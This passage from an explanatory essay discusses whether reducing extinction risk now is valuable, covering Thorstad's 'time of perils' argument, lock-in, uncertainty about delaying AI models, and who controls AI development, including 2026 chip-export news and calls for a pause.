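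Another objection is that the danger may never pass. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, reducing it now is no more valuable when the risk is high. At 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to complete four centuries, counting this one, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. At 1 per cent, removing it would also add one century, raising the number from 99 to 100.

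The result is very different if our century is a brief "time of perils". If the risk is 20 per cent this century but 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk gains 2,000 centuries on average. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far, and he isn't persuaded that settling space or growing wiser would be enough.

Lock-in could explain why the danger would pass. An institution strong enough to keep its values for a million years could probably also stop people from building weapons that could destroy it. So people who think the danger will pass may have to accept that somebody could gain the power to end it and could misuse that power.

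The ability to cause lasting effects is useful only if we can tell good effects from bad. Suppose a government delays a new AI model for a year. Researchers could use the time to make it safer, or a more reckless rival could take the lead. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large and we are 60 per cent sure that the delay helps, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if we were certain. At 51 per cent, it is a fiftieth. This uncertainty is a strong objection to detailed plans for the year 10,000. It is a weaker objection to preventing a dictatorship, since most people can say why a dictatorship would be bad, and a world without one can still correct other mistakes.

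### Who has this influence?

Most people alive in a decisive century might have very little influence over it. The companies that train the most capable models choose how fast to proceed and what values to give those models. Chip makers decide whom to supply, and a few governments can overrule both. MacAskill's question about how much good a unit of resources can do therefore has a different answer for a senior official than for an ordinary donor.

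These decisions were still changing late in 2026. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news reports, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November, after the United States tightened restrictions to keep Chinese developers from using data centres abroad. A day later the site carried a report that at least two Chinese data centres were already running advanced Nvidia chips that the company had no approval to export to China. A government and one company can redirect a large part of the world's AI hardware within weeks, but they can't fully control where it goes.

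Developers could also slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, and he thinks AI companies or governments might still agree to limit the pace. If they did, the AI Futures Project's dates would no longer apply, because those dates assume no slowdown.
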